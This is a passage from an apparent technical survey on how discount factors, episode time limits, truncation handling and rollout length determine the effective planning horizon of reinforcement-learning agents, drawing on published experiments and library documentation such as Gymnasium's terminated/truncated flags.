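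Testing is also easier in a bandit problem. Li and colleagues show how to evaluate a new algorithm on recorded traffic in which the site chose articles at random, provided that each interaction is an independent draw from the same distribution. The news site's audience changes, so using recordings from the days after a sports lead would give an estimate of 0.06 clicks per reader for politics, instead of the 0.14 it earns after the change.

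### How much more data a long horizon needs

Designers often choose a bandit formulation because they expect long horizons to require far more data. How much more depends heavily on how one measures error and counts data.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes learners that can sample any action in any state, with each reward between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the best discounted return, such a learner needs roughly 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,000.

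Much of this increase occurs because the largest possible return also rises, from 10 to 100. If the acceptable error is 1% of that maximum, the number of samples needed grows only tenfold. A run of 100 steps also provides ten times as many samples as a run of 10, so by this rough count the learner may need no more runs than before.

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed for learning must grow in proportion to the episode length H, even if the total reward in each episode is at most 1. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only with powers of log H. If H rises from 100 to 1,000,000, their bound grows by a factor of at most 27, whereas the conjecture implied a factor of 10,000.

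The algorithm starts from a finite list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one. It reuses the same data to evaluate them all, simulating each policy by looking up a recorded outcome for the current state and action, moving to the resulting state, and repeating with outcomes it has not yet used. It collects a new episode only when these simulations are too likely to run out of recorded outcomes. The list gets longer as H increases, but the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. However, the algorithm takes exponential time, and the data it needs increases steeply with the number of states and actions.

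*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gives a practical algorithm that, like LinUCB, adds bonuses for uncertainty. With S states, A actions and K episodes, its regret is at most about √(SAK) + S²A, ignoring constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the horizon H. Even in contextual bandits, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(SAK). With 10 states, 5 actions and 10,000 episodes, the first term is about 707 and the second is 500. The second term doesn't grow with K, so it makes up a smaller share of the bound as the number of episodes increases.

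*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes even the logarithm of H from the regret bound, but adds an extra term of S⁸A³. In the same example, that term equals 12.5 billion, while the total reward over 10,000 episodes is at most 10,000. The result settles a theoretical question, but the bound of Zhang, Ji and Du is far more useful at this scale.

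These results measure data in episodes. An episode of 1,000 steps still takes 1,000 interactions, which matters if each step is a day of a patient's treatment. When the number of interactions is fixed, a shorter horizon can still help, as it can for planners that learn their model from limited data.

The results also measure error against the total reward of an episode. If 1,000 steps each give up to 0.001, an error of 0.01 equals the maximum reward from ten steps. Keeping the loss below one step's reward requires ε = 1/H, and the number of episodes then grows like H². The results also require the environment's rules to be the same at every step. If the rules change, regret unavoidably grows by a factor of about √H.

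A long horizon by itself is therefore a weaker statistical reason to prefer a bandit than the number of states. In a full reinforcement learning problem, the state has to include everything that affects later rewards. If a reader's response depends on the last ten articles, each of one of five types, there are almost ten million possible histories. A bandit can leave out the history, which reduces the data it needs but makes its predictions of the next click somewhat worse. It also ignores the effects that a longer horizon would take into account, because today's article affects tomorrow's clicks through the reader's history.

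## Experiments that vary the discount factor

An experiment on discounting involves two values of γ, which may differ. The learner or planner uses the training γ in its updates or calculations, and the experimenters use the evaluation γ, usually 1 or close to it, to score the result. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) note in *POMRL* that researchers score agents for Atari games at γ = 1 but typically train them at a smaller value.

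Designers often lower the training γ because the agent then scores better at the evaluation γ. A low training γ is therefore weak evidence that an agent is short-sighted.

### Planning with a model learned from little data

A short horizon can improve a long-run score when the planner's model contains random errors. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions A and B. Each action leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to a room that gives none. A also gives an immediate reward of 0.2, so it is the better action. The agent doesn't know the probabilities and has tried each action only twice.

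In 31% of such samples, B led to the good room more often than A by chance. For a planner with γ = 0.99, the good room is worth 99, so it picks B in those cases. With γ = 0.1, the good room is worth only 0.11, less than the 0.2, so the planner always picks A. The planner with γ = 0.1 scores better even when both are evaluated at γ = 0.99.

The same planner does badly if B is the better long-run choice. If B led to the good room 90% of the time, a planner with γ = 0.1 would still pick A and lose about 39 units of expected reward at the evaluation γ. With plenty of data, a planner with γ = 0.99 would avoid this loss.

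In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this trade-off on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each with ten random actions. The planner estimated rewards and transition probabilities from the data and found the best policy for the estimated model. They repeated the planning at 11 values of γ from 0 to 0.99, then scored each policy in the true environment at γ = 0.99.

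The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every problem. Even with 50 runs, the average best γ stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. Planning at the evaluation γ of 0.99 gave a worse long-run score.

The experiment measured only score. Random problems of this kind favor short horizons because each action leads at random to one of five states, so its influence on later states soon fades. In the corridor with the side exit, a planner with γ = 0.5 takes the exit no matter how much data it has.

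Jiang and colleagues also show how a designer can choose γ without knowing the true environment. They split the data into three parts, planned with each candidate γ in a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy at γ = 0.99 in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score. No fixed value did best at every data size, but this procedure came close to the best fixed value at each. It can score a myopic policy too highly when data are scarce, because a model built from very few observations has too little randomness.

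This selection is an outer loop that chooses a planner by its results over about a hundred steps, even though the planner itself may look only two steps ahead.

### Why fewer candidate policies help

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit by counting the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the reward function held fixed.

With rewards fixed, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, barring ties, because the best action depends only on the immediate reward. As γ rises, the set of policies that are optimal for some set of transitions gains members and never loses any. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 is still optimal at γ = 0.9 if the environment is slowed so that the agent stays where it is eight times out of nine, because all policies then rank exactly as they did in the original environment at γ = 0.5.

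When γ is close enough to 1, almost any policy can be optimal. A policy is optimal if the action it takes in each state leads permanently to the highest-paying state, while every other action leads permanently to a lower-paying one. Transitions can be arranged this way for any policy in every state except the two destinations, so with ten states and two actions, at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal.

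The errors in an estimated model are in its transitions. If only a few policies could be optimal, whatever the transitions are, these errors can lead the planner to fewer wrong policies. Statisticians limit the complexity of a fitted curve for the same reason and call this regularization.

The paper turns this into a bound on the loss at the evaluation γ, written here as γₑ. With rewards between 0 and 1, S states, A actions and n samples of each action in each state, the loss is at most

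(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·N(γ)/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. N(γ) is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the price of planning with too short a horizon, and the second is the price of errors in the model. With γₑ = 0.99, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the first term from 99 to 90, while the factor 2/(1 − γ)² rises from 2 to 200. More data shrinks only the second term, so the γ that minimizes the bound rises with n.

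Arumugam, Abel and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and found the same pattern. They also calculated that the bound favors γ = 0 below about 50,000 samples and γ = 0.99 above about 900,000. But in the experiments, an intermediate γ was already best with 50 to 500 observed steps in total. The bound therefore predicts the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing γ.

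Jiang and colleagues had left open whether the number of possible policies grows gradually with γ or jumps. Arumugam and colleagues estimated this number by drawing random transitions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. Their fitted curve rises smoothly from 1 at γ = 0 to about 8 at γ = 0.5 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The much larger figure of 256 relies on specially constructed transitions, which random draws rarely resemble.

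Planners can also limit overfitting without a lower γ. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner assume that a random action would sometimes replace the one it chose, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to errors in the model. The best rate of random actions was high with little data and lower with more, nearly the reverse of the pattern for γ. A designer who had lowered γ only to prevent overfitting could therefore use this method instead and restore the long horizon.

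Data from other tasks can lengthen the best horizon too. Khetarpal and colleagues studied an agent that faces a series of related problems and has little data on each. In their simulations, giving the planner more accurate prior knowledge of what the problems had in common reduced its loss and raised the best γ. They propose rules that raise γ slowly as experience accumulates, so that a short horizon early on is temporary.

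### When the agent cannot see the full state

Lefebvre and Durand tested whether hidden information also favors a short horizon. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one of them. To estimate the Blackwell discount factor for each version, they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed.

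This threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all states looked the same to it, γ = 0 was enough, because every action led to the same observation.

The result depends on how the merged model was built. The model uses only the latest observation and treats all the states that could produce that observation as equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An agent with a memory can do better. In the corridor, an agent that sees nothing can still tell that it is in state 5 if it remembers taking four steps forward. Part of the advantage of a short horizon here therefore comes from the agent's lack of memory.

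Lefebvre and Durand also used PPO to train neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500. They trained ten agents for each combination of five values of γ (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98) and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, γ = 0.98 scored best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could score better than 0.98. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

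They interpret the result at moderate noise as a sign that hidden information had lowered the γ the task requires. A lower γ may instead have made learning from noisy data more reliable. The experiment recorded only scores, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Robots and search algorithms

With neural networks, a high γ can make learning fail. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) used TD3, an actor-critic method, to train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They varied γ between 0.9 and 1, ran each setting five times, and scored each run by total undiscounted reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

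The average score peaked at about 3,200 near γ = 0.99 and fell on both sides. Tessler and Mannor attribute the lower scores below 0.99 to myopia and those above it to unstable learning. An exact solver would not have this instability at the higher values. For this robot, a discount factor of 0.99 brings the most reward over the whole episode, but a more stable algorithm would remove the reason to stay below 1.

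The instability is easier to understand from the bootstrapped target. If the evaluation γ is 0.99, a learner that trains at γ = 0.9 uses the target

r + 0.9·V(s′) = [r + 0.99·V(s′)] − 0.09·V(s′)

The lower γ reduces every target by a share of the estimated value. When the estimate is 50, the target falls by 4.5. Estimates therefore count for less relative to observed rewards, and errors in the estimates have less effect. Tessler and Mannor compare the discount factor to a filter that removes noise, citing 2020 work by Amit, Ciosek and Meir on discounting as regularization.

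Their own method keeps the low γ but changes the reward. A second network compares pairs of recorded trajectories and learns a substitute reward whose discounted sum is higher for the trajectory with the higher true total. This raised the average score on Hopper from about 3,200 to 3,400 at γ = 0.99 and also improved scores at lower values of γ.

For any γ above 0, multiplying the reward at step t by 1/γ^t cancels the discount exactly. The agent then optimizes the undiscounted total, even if its code still sets γ = 0.9.

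Tessler and Mannor also describe an earlier method that automatically adjusts the training γ during learning to raise the return at a fixed γ of 0.99. If such a method settles on a low training γ, it does so because that value improves the return over the longer horizon.

The best γ can also depend on a constant added to the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control a genetic algorithm, a search program that improves candidate solutions through random changes and recombination. The program had to find a hidden string of n bits, and the agent chose how many new candidates to create at each step. The agent's reward was the improvement in the best solution minus the number of candidates the program evaluated.

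They trained DDQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, at five values of γ, first with the original rewards and then with a negative constant added to every reward. The table gives the average number of evaluations that the best policy from each setting needed to find a 300-bit string, divided by 300. Lower is better, and a policy derived from theory scores about 6.3.

| Training γ | Original reward | Reward with negative constant |
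|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

The best discount factor was γ = 1 with the original reward and γ = 0.99 with the constant. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the constant lowers the correct value of every action, so the agent overestimates actions it has rarely tried and explores them. The constant also penalizes long runs, which may account for some of the improvement.

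At γ = 0.99 with the original reward, the agent tended to get stuck on the smallest population size, which has the smallest penalty at each step. The same learner found a good policy at the same γ once the constant made it explore. A poor score at a low γ, or a preference for actions with small immediate penalties, can therefore come from too little exploration rather than short-sightedness.

PPO did badly on the 300-bit task at every γ, even at γ = 1, which gave it a long-run objective. With the original reward, its scores ranged from 8.40 to 8.53. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the high variance of returns over long episodes. A search over PPO's settings, in which γ could range from 0.8 to 1, chose 0.986 but did not find generally better policies.

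### Counting what the agent does

Scores measure how well a policy performs, but not whether it gives up reward now for reward later. Tessler and Mannor observed this directly in a small grid world. Each ordinary step gives −1, each step spent in a puddle gives −0.5, and reaching the goal ends the penalties. An agent two steps from the goal incurs a discounted penalty of 1 + γ if it walks there, or 0.5/(1 − γ) if it stays in the puddle forever. These are equal at γ ≈ 0.71, which matches the threshold of about 0.7 that they report. Below this threshold, the agent stays in the puddle and its total reward is −11, compared with −6.5 for the best route.

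With a substitute reward designed for a γ below this threshold, even an agent with γ = 0 would take the shortest route, like the bandit learner with shaped rewards in the corridor.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, counted how often agents gave up reward to get information before making a final choice. In their diagnosis task, each test loses 1 point of reward and is right 80% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. In their bandit task, the agent tries to find the best of four options. Each look loses 0.5, and the final choice earns 10 if correct and 1 if not.

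They compared a planner that used only reward with one that added a bonus for expected information gain. Both had a correct model of the task, so neither overfitting nor unstable learning could affect the outcome. Each figure below comes from 500 episodes.

| Task | γ | Tests or looks, with bonus | Success, with bonus | Tests or looks, reward only | Success, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
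| Diagnosis | 0.95 | 6.1 | 89% | 6.0 | 88% |
| Diagnosis | 0.99 | 9.9 | 97% | 5.8 | 90% |
| Bandit | 0.95 | 2.1 | 60% | 2.1 | 63% |
| Bandit | 0.99 | 5.0 | 86% | 2.4 | 64% |

When γ rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the planner with the bonus gathered much more information, while the reward-only planner hardly changed. At 0.99, the planner with the bonus succeeded more often than the reward-only planner, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 points in the bandit task.

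Cooper and Velasquez attribute the jump to the horizon, which they consider too short at γ = 0.95 for the number of observations needed. However, 1/(1 − γ) is 20 steps at that value, and the agents needed only five to ten. A threshold seems more likely to explain the jump. At γ = 0.95, delaying a reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by 0.5, which equals the penalty for a look in the bandit task. At 0.99, the delay reduces it by only 0.1, so another look is more likely to be worthwhile.

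The gain in reward was also smaller than the higher success rates suggest. In the diagnosis task at γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus averaged −1.56 per episode and the planner without it averaged −1.65, because the penalties for the extra tests nearly offset their benefit. The difference was larger in the bandit task, where the planner averaged 6.23 with the bonus and 5.53 without it.

Changing the discount factor can also change behavior while barely affecting the success rate. In a third task, the agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen first, which reduces its reward. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the reward-only planner's average number of listens from 2.75 to 4.20, but its rate of choosing the right door rose only from 99.0% to 99.6%. The success rate alone would not have shown the roughly 50% increase in listening.

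### Learning at several horizons at once

An agent can also learn values for many discount factors at once. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) train one network with a separate set of Q-values for each γ. The network learns each set by ordinary bootstrapping, and a weighted combination of the sets can approximate other kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic.

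Their motivation is uncertainty about risk. A single γ suits an agent that knows its chance of being cut off at each step, but an agent that doesn't know this risk should average over the possibilities. Suppose it considers γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 equally likely to be the true probability of surviving a step. A reward one step away then has a weight of 0.7, and one ten steps away has a weight of 0.17. The first step of delay reduces the weight by 30%, but the eleventh reduces it by only 10%, because almost all the remaining weight comes from the case γ = 0.9. The agent therefore chooses between distant rewards almost as if γ were 0.9. For one particular distribution over possible risks, the average is exactly hyperbolic.

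On Atari games, learning at many horizons often improved the scores of Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning, even without hyperbolic discounting. The extra predictions probably help because they push the network to learn features useful at several time scales. This experiment also compared scores, so it doesn't show whether the agents became more far-sighted.

Such a network can contain long-horizon Q-values even if the agent uses only its short-horizon Q-values to choose actions. A designer could then lengthen the agent's horizon after training by having it use the long-horizon Q-values instead.

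## Experiments with time limits and truncated episodes

In several experiments, agents learned to act for rewards well beyond the time limit of their training episodes, even though a time limit seems to bound an agent's horizon more firmly than a discount factor does. If every episode ends after 300 steps, for example, the agent never receives a reward at step 301. Whether an agent learns to act for rewards beyond the limit depends mainly on what the update does at the last step and whether the agent can see how much time is left.

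Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, as when a robot must cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps and nothing after the deadline counts. Or the limit may only serve training. Walking has no natural end, for example, but trainers reset the robot every few hundred steps so that it encounters more varied situations.

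The two readings call for different update targets. In this pseudocode, T is the limit, t counts steps from 0, and `terminated` means that the task itself has ended:

```
# The limit is part of the task
k = T - t - 1                      # steps left after this one
if terminated or k == 0:
    target = r
else:
    target = r + gamma * V(s_next, k)

# The limit is a training convenience
if terminated:
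    target = r
else:
    target = r + gamma * V(s_next)     # also at the time limit
```

In the first case, the value function takes the remaining time as a second input. Pardo and colleagues call an agent with this input time-aware. The recursion is the same as in fixed-horizon TD, except that the horizon counts down during the episode instead of moving along with the agent. In the second case, the learner bootstraps from the last state as if the episode had continued, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping.

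### When the agent cannot see the clock

Many programs mix the two readings of a time limit. They ignore rewards after the limit, as in the first reading, but don't tell the agent how much time is left. The same state then gets different targets depending on the time remaining.

Suppose episodes in the corridor with the side exit last at most three steps and start equally often in each of the five states. The agent has γ = 0.9 and always steps forward. It leaves state 4 with three, two or one steps left, equally often. In the first two cases the target is 0.9, the discounted value of state 5. In the third it is 0, because time runs out. The estimate for state 4 settles at the average, 0.6, which is wrong in all three cases.

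The error spreads backward, giving state 3 a value of 0.36, state 2 a value of 0.324, and stepping forward from state 1 a value of 0.29. The agent therefore passes up the exit, worth 0.1, and heads for a reward five steps away, although its episode will end after three. Pardo and colleagues describe this as values leaking to states from which the reward is out of reach.

| Learner, with three-step episodes | Estimated value of walking on from state 1 | Choice |
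|---|---|---|
| Time-aware | 0 | Exit |
| No clock, complete observed returns | 0 | Exit |
| No clock, one-step bootstrapping, future dropped at the limit | 0.29 | Walk |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | 0.66 | Walk |

The second learner avoids the leak because its targets never use value estimates, so a reward that can't be reached from state 1 in three steps never enters that state's average.

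The varied starting states matter here because bootstrapping can carry back only rewards that the agent has received in some episode. If all value estimates began at zero and every episode began in state 1, none of the four learners would ever receive the final reward, and all of them would take the exit. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the starting states when episodes are short.

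Some states look the same throughout an episode, as when a robot walks at a steady pace. In these states, a limit of T steps that the agent can't observe works like an extra discount. One update in T leaves out the value of the next state, so the average target is r + γ·(1 − 1/T)·V(s′). At γ = 0.99 and T = 300, this reduces the horizon from 100 steps to about 75.

### Deadlines in small test problems

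The Last Moment problem of Pardo and colleagues has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives −1 at every step until the episode ends. With ten steps per episode, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. Jumping on the first step earns 1 − 9 = −8.

A time-aware agent can learn the best plan. An agent without a clock cannot tell the tenth step from the first, so its best fixed choice is to stay and earn 0. Using complete returns doesn't help, because the agent still lacks information about its present state. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping and γ = 0.9 would also stay, even on the last step, because it values state B at −10, as if the penalties continued forever.

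In a second problem, three Q-learners that differed only in how they handled the time limit learned three different policies. The agent moves on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and end after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained each learner on random actions, with γ = 0.99, until its values converged.

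| Learner | Policy |
|---|---|
| No clock, future dropped at the limit | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to get there |
| Time-aware | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stands still |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The agent that cannot observe the remaining time has one, two or three steps left about equally often, so it bootstraps in two thirds of its updates. It values a cell next to the larger goal at 49. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, it values cells two, three and four moves away at about 31, 20 and 12. The correct value at four moves is 0, because the agent cannot reach the goal in time and should stand still. Instead, it makes three useless moves and finishes with a return of −3.

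The third learner has the longest horizon, although its episodes were just as short. When the larger goal is seven moves away and the smaller goal is next door, it estimates a value of about 40 for going to the larger goal and 19 for stepping into the smaller one. None of its training episodes contained all seven moves, but because episodes started all over the grid, each covered a short part of the route, and bootstrapping linked these parts together.

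A third problem shows how a visible deadline affects risk-taking. A car in a queue is nine slots from its exit and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of advancing it one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of advancing it but a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO agents with a clock adapted their choices to the remaining time and distance, while those without one learned various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

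The approaching deadline makes overtaking, the riskier action, optimal. On the last step, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, the agent should wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at both steps.

### Hopper's dive and its million-step run

Pardo and colleagues then gave PPO agents the remaining time as an extra input on 19 standard control tasks, most of them with 1,000-step episodes. At γ = 0.99, agents without this input often learned as quickly at first but then stopped improving. Better agents fall less often and so reach the time limit more often, which produces more conflicting targets. At γ = 1, where the future reward cut off by the time limit is larger, training without the input often failed badly.

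The clock also changed how agents behaved. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward, and its episode normally ends if it falls. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the time limit, gaining distance when a fall no longer mattered. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Without the clock and with γ = 1, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the small bonus for remaining upright.

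The dive is correct if the task ends at step 300, but it's a bad policy if the robot is supposed to keep going, because the robot would fall. To train agents to keep going, Pardo and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and partial-episode bootstrapping, again on short episodes (200 steps according to their introduction, 300 according to their methods section), and tested them for up to a million steps. The resulting agent could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Ordinary PPO did much worse, even with training episodes of 1,000 steps.

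The agent's discount gives it a horizon of about 100 steps, and to hop for two hours it only needs to keep avoiding a fall in the next few seconds. The experiment therefore does not show that it plans a million steps ahead. It does show that the 300-step limit did not affect the agent's behavior, since an agent that treated step 300 as the end would have had no reason to land its last hop safely.

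In another task, a ball pushes a cube to a target for a reward of 1, and a new target then appears at a random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the ordinary PPO agent.

Other researchers found the same benefit with different algorithms and robots. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated walkers with TD3 at γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, ten times per setting. Bootstrapping at the limit, which they call the "infinite bootstrap" trick, improved results most clearly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the walkers that frequently fall.

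In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and reset each one after a fall or after 20 seconds. The critic could learn to predict falls but not timeouts, because its input did not include the elapsed time. Bootstrapping at the timeouts greatly reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by about 10% to 20%, on both flat and rough terrain.

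In their setup, each update used 24 steps from every robot, the discount gave a horizon of 100 steps, and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, only the discount determines the objective's horizon. Without it, the horizon for a steadily walking robot would have been about 91 steps by the extra-discount formula, only 9% shorter.

### Old data and changing timeouts

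Many learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a large buffer can badly slow learning. One of their examples was a grid with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result with Q-learning, averaging over 30 runs. When they changed only the treatment of timeouts, so that the learner bootstrapped at the limit, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

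They argue that an unseen timeout looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's own behavior. An agent that stays in its starting cell for all T steps sees the episode end there once in T steps, while an agent that always leaves immediately never does. As the policy changes, the buffer still holds timeouts from places where episodes no longer end, and a larger buffer keeps them longer. Bootstrapping removes the problem because the target no longer depends on when the time limit was reached.

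### What an episode limit bounds

If the code bootstraps at the cutoff, the episode length does not limit the agent's objective, and the discount factor alone sets the horizon. A system accurately described as "trained on 300-step episodes" can therefore have an objective that includes rewards at step 1,000, although their discount weight may be small.

If the code ignores rewards after the cutoff and the agent can't tell the time, the limit weakens the influence of distant goals without removing it. The agent may also be able to tell the time even if its designers didn't intend it to. Pardo and colleagues mention that observations can contain clues to the time, such as the distance a robot has covered, and that a network with memory can partly compensate when the time isn't provided.

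A time limit firmly bounds an agent's horizon when the learner assigns no value to rewards after the cutoff and the agent can observe the remaining time. Learning from complete observed returns also keeps later rewards out of the update. But an agent with a firm deadline gives no weight to anything after it, including harm. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a race of n laps. If the task truly ends at the finish, the agent can cross the line on a course that would lead to a crash moments later. An agent trained to treat the finish as only a cutoff drives as though the race would continue, which takes slightly longer but is safer. The Hopper's dive shows a similar risk for designers who want short horizons for safety, because the policy with the strictest horizon ended in a fall.

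The deadline also stays firm only if the agent's clock keeps counting down after training. If its operators hold the clock at "300 steps left", a time-aware agent will choose every action as though 300 steps remained. Its deadline then moves back with each step, as the horizon does for a planner with a sliding window, so the agent never has a reason to dive.

Instead of bootstrapping at the cutoff, trainers can let each episode run past it. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes until the discounted rewards beyond the new end are too small to matter. This gives nearly the same objective as bootstrapping, so it also removes the nominal limit's effect on the horizon.

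### How Gymnasium came to report two kinds of ending

For years, the most common software made the distinction easy to miss. OpenAI's Gym, released in 2016, became the standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. After each step it returned a single flag, `done`, which meant that the environment needed a reset. Whether a time limit had caused this was recorded only in a separate dictionary of extra information, under the key `TimeLimit.truncated`. A typical program therefore computed

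```
target = r + gamma * (1 - done) * V(s_next)
```

which drops the future at every timeout. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial from the nonprofit that maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, labels this line incorrect. The corrected version replaces `done` with `terminated`.

The mistake was widespread. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a check of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, in which only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled timeouts correctly. Google had designed its own interface for that library, in which each step returns a discount factor instead of `done`.

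Gym's maintainers considered copying that design or using a special version of `done` that carried the extra information. They rejected both options, partly because old programs would have kept running incorrectly without raising an error. They also wanted the environment to stay independent of the learning method, and a discount factor belongs to the method. They chose to return two separate flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, which forced users to update their code. According to Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* (2022), the maintainers made the change because most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were incorrect. The notes list the new format as arriving in version 0.25.0 on July 13, 2022 and becoming the default in version 0.26.0 on September 6.

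The flag for a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, reaching the limit counts as termination, and according to the documentation, designers should include the remaining time in the agent's observations. Gymnasium provides a wrapper, a small add-on to an environment, that does this. Reaching a limit imposed from outside the task counts as truncation, as does stopping a robot because it has left the permitted area.

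Separate flags for termination and truncation don't help if the program bootstraps from the wrong state. Gymnasium's parallel environments used to reset immediately at the end of an episode and return the first observation of the next one, storing the true last observation elsewhere. A program that bootstrapped from the returned observation would use the next episode's value in the current episode's last target. Since version 1.0, the returned observation is the true last one, as Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* explains.

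### What current training libraries do

Several libraries now bootstrap at timeouts by design. Rudin and colleagues criticized Stable-Baselines, among other popular libraries, for not distinguishing timeouts from other endings, but its successor, Stable-Baselines3, does so by default. The code that PPO and the related method A2C share, *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, checks whether a time limit ended the episode. If so, it adds γ times the critic's value of the last observation to the final reward. A user who sets a 300-step limit with the standard wrapper and changes nothing else therefore gets an objective without that limit.

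In robotics, mjlab's *Terminations* says designers should mark each ending condition as a timeout or a failure, and that the agent should bootstrap (estimate future value) beyond a timeout but not beyond a failure. The `time_out=True` setting therefore determines whether the episode limit affects the horizon. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for off-policy methods, which learn from stored data. For one such method, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) stores the last observation before each reset so the current critic can evaluate it whenever the learner reuses that step.

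Some programs still ignore timeouts. In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a user points out that the PureJaxRL library does this, and a reply suggests that handling timeouts correctly rarely changes performance much. That is plausible where episodes are long compared with the discount horizon or usually end in failure, but it conflicts with the gains that Rudin and colleagues measured.

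Training software also cuts experience at places that are neither terminations nor time limits. For example, a learner may collect 24 steps, update, and then continue the same episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, still includes the value of the next state at the edge of such a batch because the episode continues. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) applies the same rule to AI research agents whose long projects involve more text than a model can process at once. The training program splits each project into several samples, then rejoins them to calculate values, and stops bootstrapping only at a true end of the task. As with the length of a Hopper episode, the length of a stored sample therefore says little about the training horizon.

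## Experiments that shorten rollouts and search depth

Many learning programs process experience in short pieces and use a value estimate for everything after each piece. Researchers call a piece a rollout when the program simulates it instead of recording it. Its length can change while the task and the discount factor stay the same. How far-sighted the agent becomes then depends largely on the value estimate, much as a planner's far-sightedness depends on its terminal value.

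### Dreamer with and without a value function

The clearest comparison comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*. Their agent, Dreamer, learns to control simulated robots from images by repeating four steps:

1. It trains a world model on recorded experience. Given a state and an action, this network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Starting from states in the recordings, it simulates its own policy inside the world model for H steps.
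3. It computes λ-returns for the simulated states from the predicted rewards and a learned value function.
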